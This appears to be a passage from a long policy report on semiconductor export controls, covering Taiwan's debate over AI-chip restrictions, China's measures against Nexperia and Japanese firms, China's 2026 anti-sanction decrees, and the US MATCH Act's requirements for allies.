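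Lawyers at the November hearing worried more about uncertainty. An exporter often cannot tell whether a foreign customer will resell a server, and most Taiwanese companies are too small to investigate. The lawyers asked for rules that distinguish companies that knew about a resale from those whose customers deceived them. TSMC sent three representatives, who did not speak. The ministry said that many small companies have no internal system for checking exports. It ran 18 information sessions for companies in 2026, a modest number for an industry of this size.

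Fear of Beijing probably explains some of the caution. When Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States, but no major economic punishment followed. A broader ban on AI chips would be more provocative because it would name China as a whole. In April 2026 China introduced new rules for retaliating against foreign sanctions. An economist at the Chung-Hua Institution has warned that Taiwanese engineers in Shanghai could be caught between the two legal systems, and that China might stop some from leaving. Wang Kuo-chen, a researcher at the same institution, told the hearing that Taiwan need not fear Chinese economic pressure, because China now buys few Taiwanese farm products and its provinces need to sell their rare earths. He may be right about trade, but his argument does not address the risk to engineers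 working in China.

The government has already found it hard to use chips for political ends. In September 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its representative office there, then withdrew the measure two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon but would respond if others harmed its interests. A control on AI chips for China has a much better security justification than the South Africa measure did, and would have American support.

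Some supporters of stricter controls still advise Taiwan against copying Washington. In August 2026 a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank recommended that the government review the organisations the United States had listed before 2022 and fill the gaps in its own list, without automatically adopting every American designation (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026). This seems sensible, because the United States adds companies for many reasons, some of which have little to do with Taiwan's security, and sometimes removes them as part of a trade deal. If Taiwan adopted every listing, its companies would lose customers whenever Washington changed its mind, and its courts would have to punish people for breaking rules whose reasons Taiwan had never examined. However, reviewing each case can cause delays, and Taiwan took six years to follow the United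 States on Huawei.

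## China's countermeasures against the Netherlands and Japan

China responded to Taiwan's listing of Huawei mostly with insults, but it has taken concrete measures against the Netherlands and Japan. Since October 2025 it has blocked exports of a Dutch company's car chips, barred Japanese defence organisations from receiving Chinese goods with military uses, and demanded large deposits on a Japanese chipmaking gas. Both countries have sided with Washington by restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China. The action against the Netherlands is broadly a response to this, though an indirect one, while most of the measures against Japan respond to a dispute over Taiwan.

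### A Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner

Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that was once part of Philips, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. These chips are unrelated to AI, and the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines do not affect them. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

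Factories in Hamburg and Manchester make Nexperia's wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines turn them into finished chips. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) that about 70% of shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, China, before the dispute. That plant could not operate without European wafers, and the European factories had few other places to send them.

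The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but this did not restrict its subsidiary Nexperia, because American rules treated subsidiaries as separate companies. BIS changed this on 29 September 2025 with the affiliates rule. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the rule applies a listed company's licence requirements to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company holds 30% of a firm and another holds 25%, the rule covers the firm, which faces the stricter of the two owners' restrictions. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so suppliers would have needed American licences to send Nexperia machines, parts or software subject to the EAR.

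A day later the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for one year, but normal production could continue. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" that might leave Europe without Nexperia's products in an emergency.

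Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that US officials had warned the Dutch that restrictions would probably escalate unless Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, left his post. Zhang was also trying to avoid US sanctions. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that his lawyer told a Dutch court that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories to reduce the risk of a US blacklisting. Other executives had not known about the plan, called Project Rainbow.

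The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found indications that Zhang had changed strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. It also found that the company had stopped honouring agreements with the Dutch ministry and had announced the dismissal of European managers. So American policy probably contributed to the Dutch order, both through the warnings to The Hague and through Zhang's reaction to the threat of sanctions. But the Dutch also had complaints that did not depend on US policy, such as the allegation that Zhang had placed large orders with another company he owned.

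### The export block and the carmakers

China suspended exports of Nexperia's finished chips from the country on 4 October, according to Jacobs in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. The Dutch government did not announce its order until 12 October. The same month, the Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang and placed nearly all the voting rights in Wingtech's Nexperia shares under an independent administrator.

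Chips like Nexperia's are cheap, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it, and a car missing a single part cannot leave the factory. Honda stopped making some models, Nissan cut production at two plants, and Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz warned about their supplies. These companies are Japanese and German, so China's block gave their governments a reason to want a quick settlement. That was probably more effective than anything Beijing could have done to the Netherlands alone.

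The dispute eased as a result of a trade truce that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, at a meeting the Dutch did not attend. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its newest restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. China eased the block on Nexperia's chips in early November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described China's steps to restore supplies as "a show of goodwill".

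This settled the dispute between the governments, but the one inside the company continued. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control. The Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them, and the Chinese unit had declared itself independent (Evertiq, *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership*, 2026).

### Two companies called Nexperia

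Each half has since tried to operate without the other. The Dutch side planned to spend $300 million expanding its Malaysian plant and set an internal goal of moving 90% of its production sourcing outside China by mid-2026. The Chinese side has brought in Chinese wafer suppliers, cut some prices, and begun trial production on 12-inch wafers, which took place in July and August 2026. Each 12-inch wafer yields at least 2.2 times as many chips as an 8-inch one. The Chinese side expects to make its three main product lines entirely within China by the end of the year.

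The owners and managers have meanwhile gone to court in both countries.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | The Enterprise Chamber orders an investigation into Nexperia's management |
| May | Wingtech sues Nexperia and three of its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) |
| August | Wingtech announces that the Dongguan court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets |
| Early November | Nexperia starts proceedings against Wingtech in Amsterdam for $2 billion |
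| 11 November | The Enterprise Chamber orders Wingtech to withdraw claims from the Chinese court, with penalties of up to €300 million |

Wingtech brought its Chinese suit under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, arguing that the Dutch order and court rulings discriminated against a Chinese company. It says that the November ruling has no legal effect in China and that it will appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A company with people and assets in both countries may therefore be unable to obey the courts of both.

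The Dutch and Chinese governments have been trying to ease their dispute. Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma went to Beijing in July 2026 to "put an end to the recent period of disagreement" over Nexperia and ASML (NL Times, *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry then said both sides agreed that the companies should resolve the matter through consultation (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing in November, but the lawsuits continue.

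The dispute has badly hurt Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. It lost 623 million yuan in that period, after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. The Dutch half of Nexperia was slowly recovering in August, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia is op goede weg met herstel, zegt interim-topman* (2026). China gained a domestic supply of a common car part, which may matter more to Beijing than Wingtech's share price. But carmakers learned not to depend on one plant in Dongguan, so a second block would be less useful than the first.

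### Japan after the Taiwan remarks

In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Beijing advised its citizens against travelling to Japan and restricted imports of Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japan, and the next day it opened an investigation into a Japanese chipmaking gas, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim.

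China then began restricting exports to named Japanese organisations. On 24 February the Commerce Ministry put 20 on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list, and on 29 June it added 40 more across the two lists. Chinese companies may not export dual-use goods to anyone on the control list. According to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026), the ban also covers foreigners who hold goods of Chinese origin, so a German trader may not pass on Chinese dual-use materials to them. The US similarly claims control over US-origin goods wherever they are. To export to organisations on the watch list, companies must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military (Business Standard, *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list for dual-use items*, 2026).

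These rounds appear to target Japan's defence sector. February's lists included Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' shipbuilding company and the carmaker Subaru, which also builds aircraft. June's added research institutes of the Japanese defence ministry and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi, Komatsu and Fujitsu. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to curb "neo-militarism" and cited Japan's deployment of missiles. It did not mention chip controls in its published explanations.

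The timing supports this account. When the curbs began, Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment had been in force for two and a half years, while Takaichi had made her remarks just two months earlier. The Netherlands, whose lithography rules probably hurt Chinese chipmakers more than Japan's controls did, has not faced a similar series of listings. Some of the materials that Japanese defence firms have lost access to, such as rare earths, also go into civilian products, so the curbs may still frighten companies outside the defence industry. Toyota's 2024 warning about minerals concerned this risk.

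### The deposits on dichlorosilane

The measure most closely linked to chips targets dichlorosilane, a gas that factories use to deposit thin films containing silicon on wafers. On 7 September 2026 the Commerce Ministry preliminarily found that Japanese producers were dumping it, or selling it abroad at unfairly low prices. From the next day, importers had to leave a deposit with customs, at a rate of 80.8% for Denal Silane, a joint venture of the Japanese company Denka and the French company Air Liquide, and 99.2% for Shin-Etsu Chemical and all other producers in Japan.

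The burden is a little higher than the rate suggests, because the ministry's notice adds value-added tax to the deposit:

deposit = customs value × deposit rate × (1 + VAT rate)

At China's standard VAT rate of 13%, a customer that buys $100 of gas from Shin-Etsu has to deposit about $112 up front. It may get the money back if the final ruling clears the producers.

Beijing presents the dichlorosilane case as ordinary trade enforcement. A ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026) that the domestic industry had asked for the investigation. Japanese and American news agencies read it as retaliation over Taiwan. The investigation began one day after the dual-use curbs, which is hard to explain otherwise. Both explanations can be true, because China wants to develop its own chipmaking chemicals, and a government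 looking for a Japanese product to penalise would naturally choose one that its own companies hope to make. None of the reports links the case to a new Japanese export control.

The affected trade is small. China imported $2.6 million of the gas from Japan in July 2026, about a third of its total imports, according to The Straits Times' *China hits Japan with anti-dumping measures on chip chemical* (2026). At that rate, annual imports from Japan would be around $31 million, well under 1% of what Japan's largest toolmakers sell in China. South Korea had already overtaken Japan as the main supplier in 2025, so most Chinese factories can buy elsewhere. Factories that need the purest gas may not be able to, since Japan leads in that grade, and for them Beijing's deposit raises costs within China's own chip industry.

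Japan protested, and its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, promised to "respond appropriately" to protect Japanese companies, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

### Licences for minerals

China's strongest leverage is its control of minerals. It dominates the refining of gallium and germanium, which are used in radar, fast-charging electronics and fibre optics. It also dominates the refining of rare earths, which are used to make magnets for motors in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023, nine days after Japan's equipment rule took effect and a month before the Dutch one. The requirement covered every destination, so Beijing could describe it in the same neutral terms that Tokyo and The Hague used for their rules. Of all China's measures, this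 is the most plausible response to the allies' chip controls.

| Chinese measure | Began | What it most likely answered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all countries | August 2023 | American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls | In force |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | New US chip controls, announced a day earlier | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
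| Licences for certain rare earths, all countries | April 2025 | US tariffs | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, all countries | October 2025 | The affiliates rule and other US measures | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Block on Nexperia's chips | October 2025 | The Dutch order | Lifted |
| Dual-use curbs and 80 listings, Japan | January 2026 | Remarks on Taiwan and Japanese rearmament | In force |
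| Deposits on dichlorosilane, Japan | September 2026 | Mainly the Taiwan dispute | Provisional |

China's October 2025 controls went furthest. They would have required Chinese licences for some goods made abroad with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content by value, and special review of sales for advanced chipmaking. The licence requirement resembled the US de minimis rule but had a far lower threshold. China announced the controls ten days after the US affiliates rule took effect, and suspended them a month later in exchange for the suspension of that rule.

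China suspended the additional layer of rare-earth export controls, but ordinary licensing continues, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) points out. An official in Beijing can therefore still delay a shipment to a Dutch or Japanese factory without announcing a new policy.

The truce between the US and China was due to end in November 2026, but the two governments extended it by two months. BIS has suspended the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026)), and China's wider rare-earth controls are due to return on the same date. China's near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers stays suspended until 27 January, according to UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet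 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the first deadline.

The Netherlands and Japan are not parties to the US-China truce, but they would be affected if it collapsed. China's October 2025 controls applied to all countries, so Dutch and Japanese manufacturers would face them. Nexperia would also come under the US affiliates rule again, because the rule is based on ownership and Wingtech still owns its shares despite losing its votes. Japan benefits less from the truce than the other allies because it does not cover China's dual-use curbs on Japan. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reported that it was unclear whether Beijing would offer Tokyo similar relief.

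### Penalties for obeying foreign rules

China also wants to make it risky for companies to comply with other countries' restrictions. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two decrees. Decree 834 lets the government investigate and punish foreign organisations that interrupt supplies to Chinese companies or discriminate against them. Decree 835 concerns "improper" extraterritorial measures, meaning foreign rules that Beijing thinks reach too far beyond the issuing country's borders.

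According to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026), Decree 835 lets China's Ministry of Justice decide whether a foreign measure is improper and forbid everyone in China to comply with it. Foreign organisations that help carry out the measure can be put on a Malicious Entity List, with consequences including frozen assets, fines and trade bans. The penalties can extend to any company that a listed organisation actually controls, and officials judge control case by case instead of by a fixed share of ownership. Chinese companies can sue for damages anyone whose compliance has harmed them, and serious violations can be crimes.

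In the decree's first months, the ministry used it against the European Union. It objected in May to an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and in August to an EU investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com's plan to buy the German chain Ceconomy, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). On 2 May the Commerce Ministry used blocking rules from 2021 for the first time, against US sanctions on five Chinese companies. No reported order concerns Dutch or Japanese licensing of chipmaking machines.

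One reason may be that a Dutch licence requirement for a machine leaving the Netherlands is hard to call extraterritorial, while an American rule about the same machine is a much easier target. ASML's position under Chinese law probably improved when the Dutch took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i from Washington. The MATCH Act could reverse this by making ASML refuse customers on Washington's orders. But the distinction is not safe to rely on, since the ministry has already applied the decree to a European review of a takeover in Germany.

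### Export rules in The Hague and Tokyo

Chinese pressure changed Dutch policy on Nexperia. Karremans suspended his order within seven weeks of the export block and said China's steps on supply were the reason. But the order dealt with who could run the company and was not an export control. Dutch controls on machines did not loosen, and the newest immersion machines moved to the EU's common list in the same month as the settlement.

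The Dutch government still allows servicing in China and opposes the MATCH Act, and both positions suit Beijing. Xu (2026) reported in *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs* that chip companies also joined a Dutch delegation to China in June 2026. But the government had been resisting American requests on servicing for more than a year before the Nexperia dispute, and ASML's sales explain that position well enough.

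Japan has kept tightening its controls, extending them only weeks after the January curbs. Takaichi's government has also continued its military plans. In Global Times' *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (2026), Chinese researcher Lü Chao acknowledged that earlier measures had not restrained Japan and saw this as a reason for more.

Chinese pressure did change one American export rule, the affiliates rule, which Washington has now suspended twice to restore rare earth supplies. A Dutch or Japanese minister could reasonably conclude that China's mineral controls work best against the United States, which started the dispute.

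The public record shows the rules that governments adopt but very little about the ones they decide against. The Dutch ministry could have approved a few more machines after November 2025 without anyone outside noticing. In Tokyo, officials who remember Toyota's warning may have dropped proposals before they reached a public consultation. That would have affected only new controls, since the main gaps in Japan's rules date from 2023.

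## The MATCH Act: a US bill to make allies adopt the same controls

In December 2024 BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan. Without that exemption, the United States could have closed many of the gaps in Dutch and Japanese rules. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would end the exemption for any ally that does not adopt controls like the American ones by a fixed date.

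### The exemption of December 2024

The US rule of 2 December 2024 covers advanced chipmaking machines bound for China even if their only link to the United States is a chip made with American technology, but it exempts machines shipped from about thirty countries. Most of these countries are in Europe, including the Netherlands and Germany, and the rest are Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan also make chipmaking equipment but are not exempt.

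BIS exempted governments that it trusted to run equivalent controls. The exemption was also a compromise with the Netherlands and Japan, which had both objected to direct American control.

The exemption depends on where a machine ships from, so it treats competitors differently. Lam Research builds many of its machines in Malaysia and needs an American licence to ship a listed one from there to China. Tokyo Electron ships from Japan and needs only a Japanese licence, or none if Japan has not listed the machine. BIS set no date for checking whether the exempt governments had matched the US controls.

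### Which machines and plants

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version that month. Both sponsors are Republicans, but the bills also had Democratic co-sponsors. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). This version is probably the best guide to the final law, because its servicing provisions match what negotiators have reportedly agreed for the defence bill.

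The committee's text restricts sales of "key chokepoint" equipment to anyone in China, and sales of almost anything to certain plants. A machine or component qualifies as key chokepoint equipment if US law can apply to it and no "country of concern" makes a comparable one in high volume. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others that the secretary of state designates from the US arms-embargo list. An ordinary etching tool might not qualify because Chinese firms already make good ones, but immersion lithography machines would continue to qualify for years.

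The bill puts some equipment on the list regardless of what officials conclude, including the advanced tools that BIS already controls for all of China. It also lists immersion DUV machines, but omits a set of parameters that limits the current American control. These parameters appear to be the overlay figures, so ASML's NXT:1965i, which falls just outside both the Dutch and the American limits, would probably need a licence.

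Officials must also consider components, such as light sources, lasers, optics and the chucks that hold a wafer flat. ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Any friendly country that makes a listed component counts as an "allied supplier country" and has the same obligations as the Netherlands, so the bill could also apply to Germany.

The restricted plants include any advanced-chip plant in a country of concern. They also include plants owned by SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, to the extent that US rules on customers and uses already restricted those companies at the start of 2026. The bill also covers Chinese toolmakers' plants, which would make it harder for firms such as Naura to buy foreign parts for the machines they build.

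Existing US rules depend heavily on what each plant makes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers want to stop Chinese companies from buying equipment for older plants and later moving it to advanced ones. Restricting a whole company prevents this but also restricts plants that really do make simple chips.

The bill would exempt foreign-owned plants in China that exist when it becomes law, as long as they remain owned by a company from outside the countries of concern. This would cover Samsung's plant in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC's in Nanjing. These plants would still need the licences they need now, so BIS could still refuse tools for SK Hynix's nearly empty hall in Dalian. The text is unclear on whether a new production line in an old plant counts as existing.

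### What allies would have to adopt

American officials would have to start talks with allies as soon as the bill became law. An ally would have to require a licence for sales of the listed machines anywhere in China, refuse those licences by default, and require a licence for servicing the machines. For the restricted plants, it would have to refuse licences by default for every product under US jurisdiction, including ordinary parts that are on no control list.

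The Netherlands and Japan already license most of the listed machines, so the first requirement would mainly change how they decide applications. Dutch ministers would have to give up the case-by-case review they have defended since 2023. The requirement for restricted plants would be harder to meet because neither country has a general rule against sending unlisted goods to a commercial chip factory, and both might need new legislation. Even Japan's 2023 rule, which only lengthened an existing list, took effect 114 days after it was announced.

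The bill also accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", which could allow Japan's METI to give companies private instructions instead of publishing a rule that names Chinese factories. American officials would then have to judge whether those instructions worked.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) offers allies no money, tariff relief or market access in return for adopting the controls. It describes an agreement reached with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable path, but the administration would have to find those incentives itself.

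### If an ally refuses

At the deadline, the Commerce and State departments must certify to Congress that all the allied supplier countries have adopted the controls, or name those that have not. The commerce secretary must then extend US controls to machines from the named countries and prohibit exports from those countries to the restricted plants.

The committee's text suggests several ways to do this:

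- Removing the December 2024 exemption, so that the existing foreign direct product rule applies to ASML or Tokyo Electron.
- Restricting what foreign companies may do with American components. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, for example, makes light sources in California, and BIS could forbid their use in machines for China.
- Using General Prohibition 10, an existing rule against servicing or otherwise dealing with goods that one knows someone exported in breach of US law.

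BIS would also have to write to the chief executives of the affected companies explaining the controls and penalties, which would make it hard for a company to claim it didn't know the rules. ASML would have trouble fighting the new rules in court because the bill keeps the exemption that protects US export rules from most ordinary legal challenges.

Once any ally has failed the test, the House bill requires a US licence for all servicing at the restricted plants, not just servicing of that ally's machines. Read literally, this clause could subject Tokyo Electron's repairs to US licensing because of a Dutch refusal, even if Japan had done everything required. The Senate bill limits the requirement to the country at fault.

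An ally that adopts the controls later can get its authority back if Commerce and State choose to end or change the American controls on goods from that country. If they later find that the ally has materially weakened its rules, they must reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The committee added that an ally can weaken its rules through the way it grants licences, and required arrangements for monitoring. The Dutch government, which keeps its licensing decisions secret, would probably have to show many of them to American officials.

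### Softer versions of the bill

Baumgartner's original U.S. House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), was much harsher than the committee's version.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Committee version, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
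| Licences for listed machines | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted plants | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Companies restricted by name or type | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers and their partners | The same | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Chinese toolmakers |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

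The committee also dropped a requirement to control all cryogenic etching tools, which cut the deep holes in flash memory at very low temperatures. The text still covers the other advanced tools that BIS already controls for all of China, so Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* overstates the change when it concludes that DUV lithography is the only countrywide prohibition left.

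The Senate bill has no expiry date and sets a stricter test than the House bill for overriding an ally, although ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the original versions as identical in substance. Under the Senate bill, officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially undermine American security. An administration unwilling to certify this would have no clear duty to act, although it would have missed the deadline for making one certification or the other.

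The Senate bill also says China has caught up only if its suppliers can meet 75% of demand from all the countries of concern and advanced chipmakers elsewhere are at least as willing to buy the Chinese tool as the market leader's. Few Chinese tools would meet both conditions, so machines would stay on the list for longer. The House versions leave "high volume" undefined.

In June Baumgartner submitted another revision for the House defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It kept the 240-day period and would have let officials certify to Congress confidentially. Confidentiality would suit the Dutch and Japanese governments, which never published the terms of their January 2023 understanding with Washington, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether allies had matched American controls.

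Negotiators had not released the final defence-bill text by 4 December. Eastland reported that the bill had changed little but that the wording on servicing was softer. ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, but would not face an outright ban.

The softer wording may help ASML less than it appears to. The committee's version requires officials to certify to Congress that servicing applications face the same presumption of denial as exports. It defines servicing to include remote help, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. But a replacement laser is also an export, and the bill prohibits exports to restricted plants from an ally that has not complied. ASML might therefore get permission to send an engineer but not the part. The final text or a later BIS rule would have to settle this.

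### Dates after enactment

President Trump signed last year's defence bill on 18 December. If he signed this one on the same date in 2026, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Step | House and Senate bills as introduced | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify machines and plants | 16 February 2027 | 18 March 2027 |
| Officials tell Congress how talks are going | 18 March 2027 | 17 April 2027 |
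| Deadline for allies | 17 May 2027 | 15 August 2027 |
| Deadline with the longest extension | 15 August 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| Expiry | 18 December 2031 (House only) | 18 December 2031 |

Under the original bills, allies would have 90 days to act after officials finished the list. The committee's version would give them 150 days. Officials could extend the deadline only once, and only if an ally was already taking concrete, verifiable steps.

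The final text probably gives allies 240 days. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, published after Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December, puts the deadline at eight months. Several November articles gave 150 days, perhaps because they relied on the bills as introduced. Officials could miss either deadline, since the bill has no penalty for late departments.

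A lithography machine can run for a decade or more, so American control over one sold in 2027 could lapse while it was still in use. Cases and obligations that began before the expiry date would continue.

### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China "can't make their own chips". This is an exaggeration, because Chinese factories already own hundreds of DUV machines, which the bill would not take away.

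The MATCH Act then needed to be attached to a larger bill to get through Congress. By 15 July it was in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, according to a newsletter published by Senator Banks's office (2026). The defence bill was unusually contentious and had far less support from both parties than the MATCH Act. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats voting against it because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason.

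In August three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep the chip measures in the final bill (Chalfant 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Three House committee chairmen made a similar appeal on 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. Senator Tim Scott's approval on 3 December removed the last known obstacle to including the bill. Eastland notes that the bill had just come through the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for changes.

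Trump cannot strike out one part of a bill, so he would have to sign or veto the whole defence package. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto. He could sign this one and still issue a written statement objecting that some provisions interfere with his control of foreign policy, as presidents often do.

Trump is due to meet Xi Jinping at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If Congress has voted by then, Trump could not offer to remove the MATCH Act, but he could offer to delay signing it or to enforce it lightly. Xi could threaten to bring back the wider rare-earth controls that China has suspended. If the vote comes after the summit, Chinese objections could still influence lawmakers, though the political mood after Huang's resignation makes this unlikely.

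### Opposition in Europe

The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed" (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). UA.News reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill very careless and unnecessary, because agreements already exist, and said he would write to Congress on his government's behalf.

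Germany has objected too, according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The article also cites an argument from the Center for European Policy Analysis that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that Europeans doubt Washington's commitment to helping with it. A government that wants American help against Russia may still decide that a dispute with Washington over machines for China is not worth having.

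The European Commission has been more careful. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said publicly that allies should discuss and agree on export controls, not impose them. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that he privately asked EU trade ministers to be discreet to avoid a reaction from Washington. When the Europeans complained, White House officials reportedly answered that the bill came from Congress and that the administration had not wanted it. Ricketts ruled out changes to protect European industry.

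The EU could respond with the Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation written to counter American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws named in its annex. Companies can sue for losses that those laws cause them, and European courts will not enforce foreign judgments based on them. The Commission can let a company comply if it would otherwise suffer serious harm. The Commission would first have to add the MATCH Act to the annex, and the European Parliament or the member states could object.

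The precedent is discouraging. In 2018 the Commission took about two months to add the Iran sanctions restored by the first Trump administration to the EU's blocking statute. Large European companies such as Total left Iran anyway, because they feared losing the American market more than a penalty at home. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving a reason, but must prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests it acted to obey American law.

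ASML would be in a worse position than Total, since it cannot build its machines without American components. European law could forbid it from refusing a Chinese customer to comply with the MATCH Act, while American law forbade the sale. The conflict would disappear if the Dutch government refused the export licence, because ASML would then be obeying Dutch law. The European statute would therefore help only if the Dutch government were willing to approve sales that the US opposed and let ASML take the risk, and it may be more useful as a threat than in practice.

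### Equal treatment, gaps and stockpiles

Supporters of the MATCH Act want American toolmakers and their foreign competitors to face the same rules. ASML sold 70% of its advanced immersion systems to China in 2024, up from 26% in 2022, according to House Select Committee on China findings summarised in AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025).

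Equal rules would help American firms less than this suggests. A Chinese factory that cannot buy a machine from Tokyo Electron could not buy the American equivalent either, so some of the orders would go to Chinese toolmakers. American firms would gain mainly because Japanese and Dutch rivals would no longer earn money from customers that American firms cannot supply. Applied Materials also depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does, and adding any machine to the countrywide list would reduce its sales too.

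The argument about gaps is stronger. The bill would cover servicing and the older immersion machines. It would also stop companies from buying tools for one plant and using them in another, which a Dutch list of machine types cannot easily do. Opponents reply that governments could close each gap by agreement, as they did with the 1970i and 1980i. But the US has been making requests for more than two years, and the gap on servicing remains.

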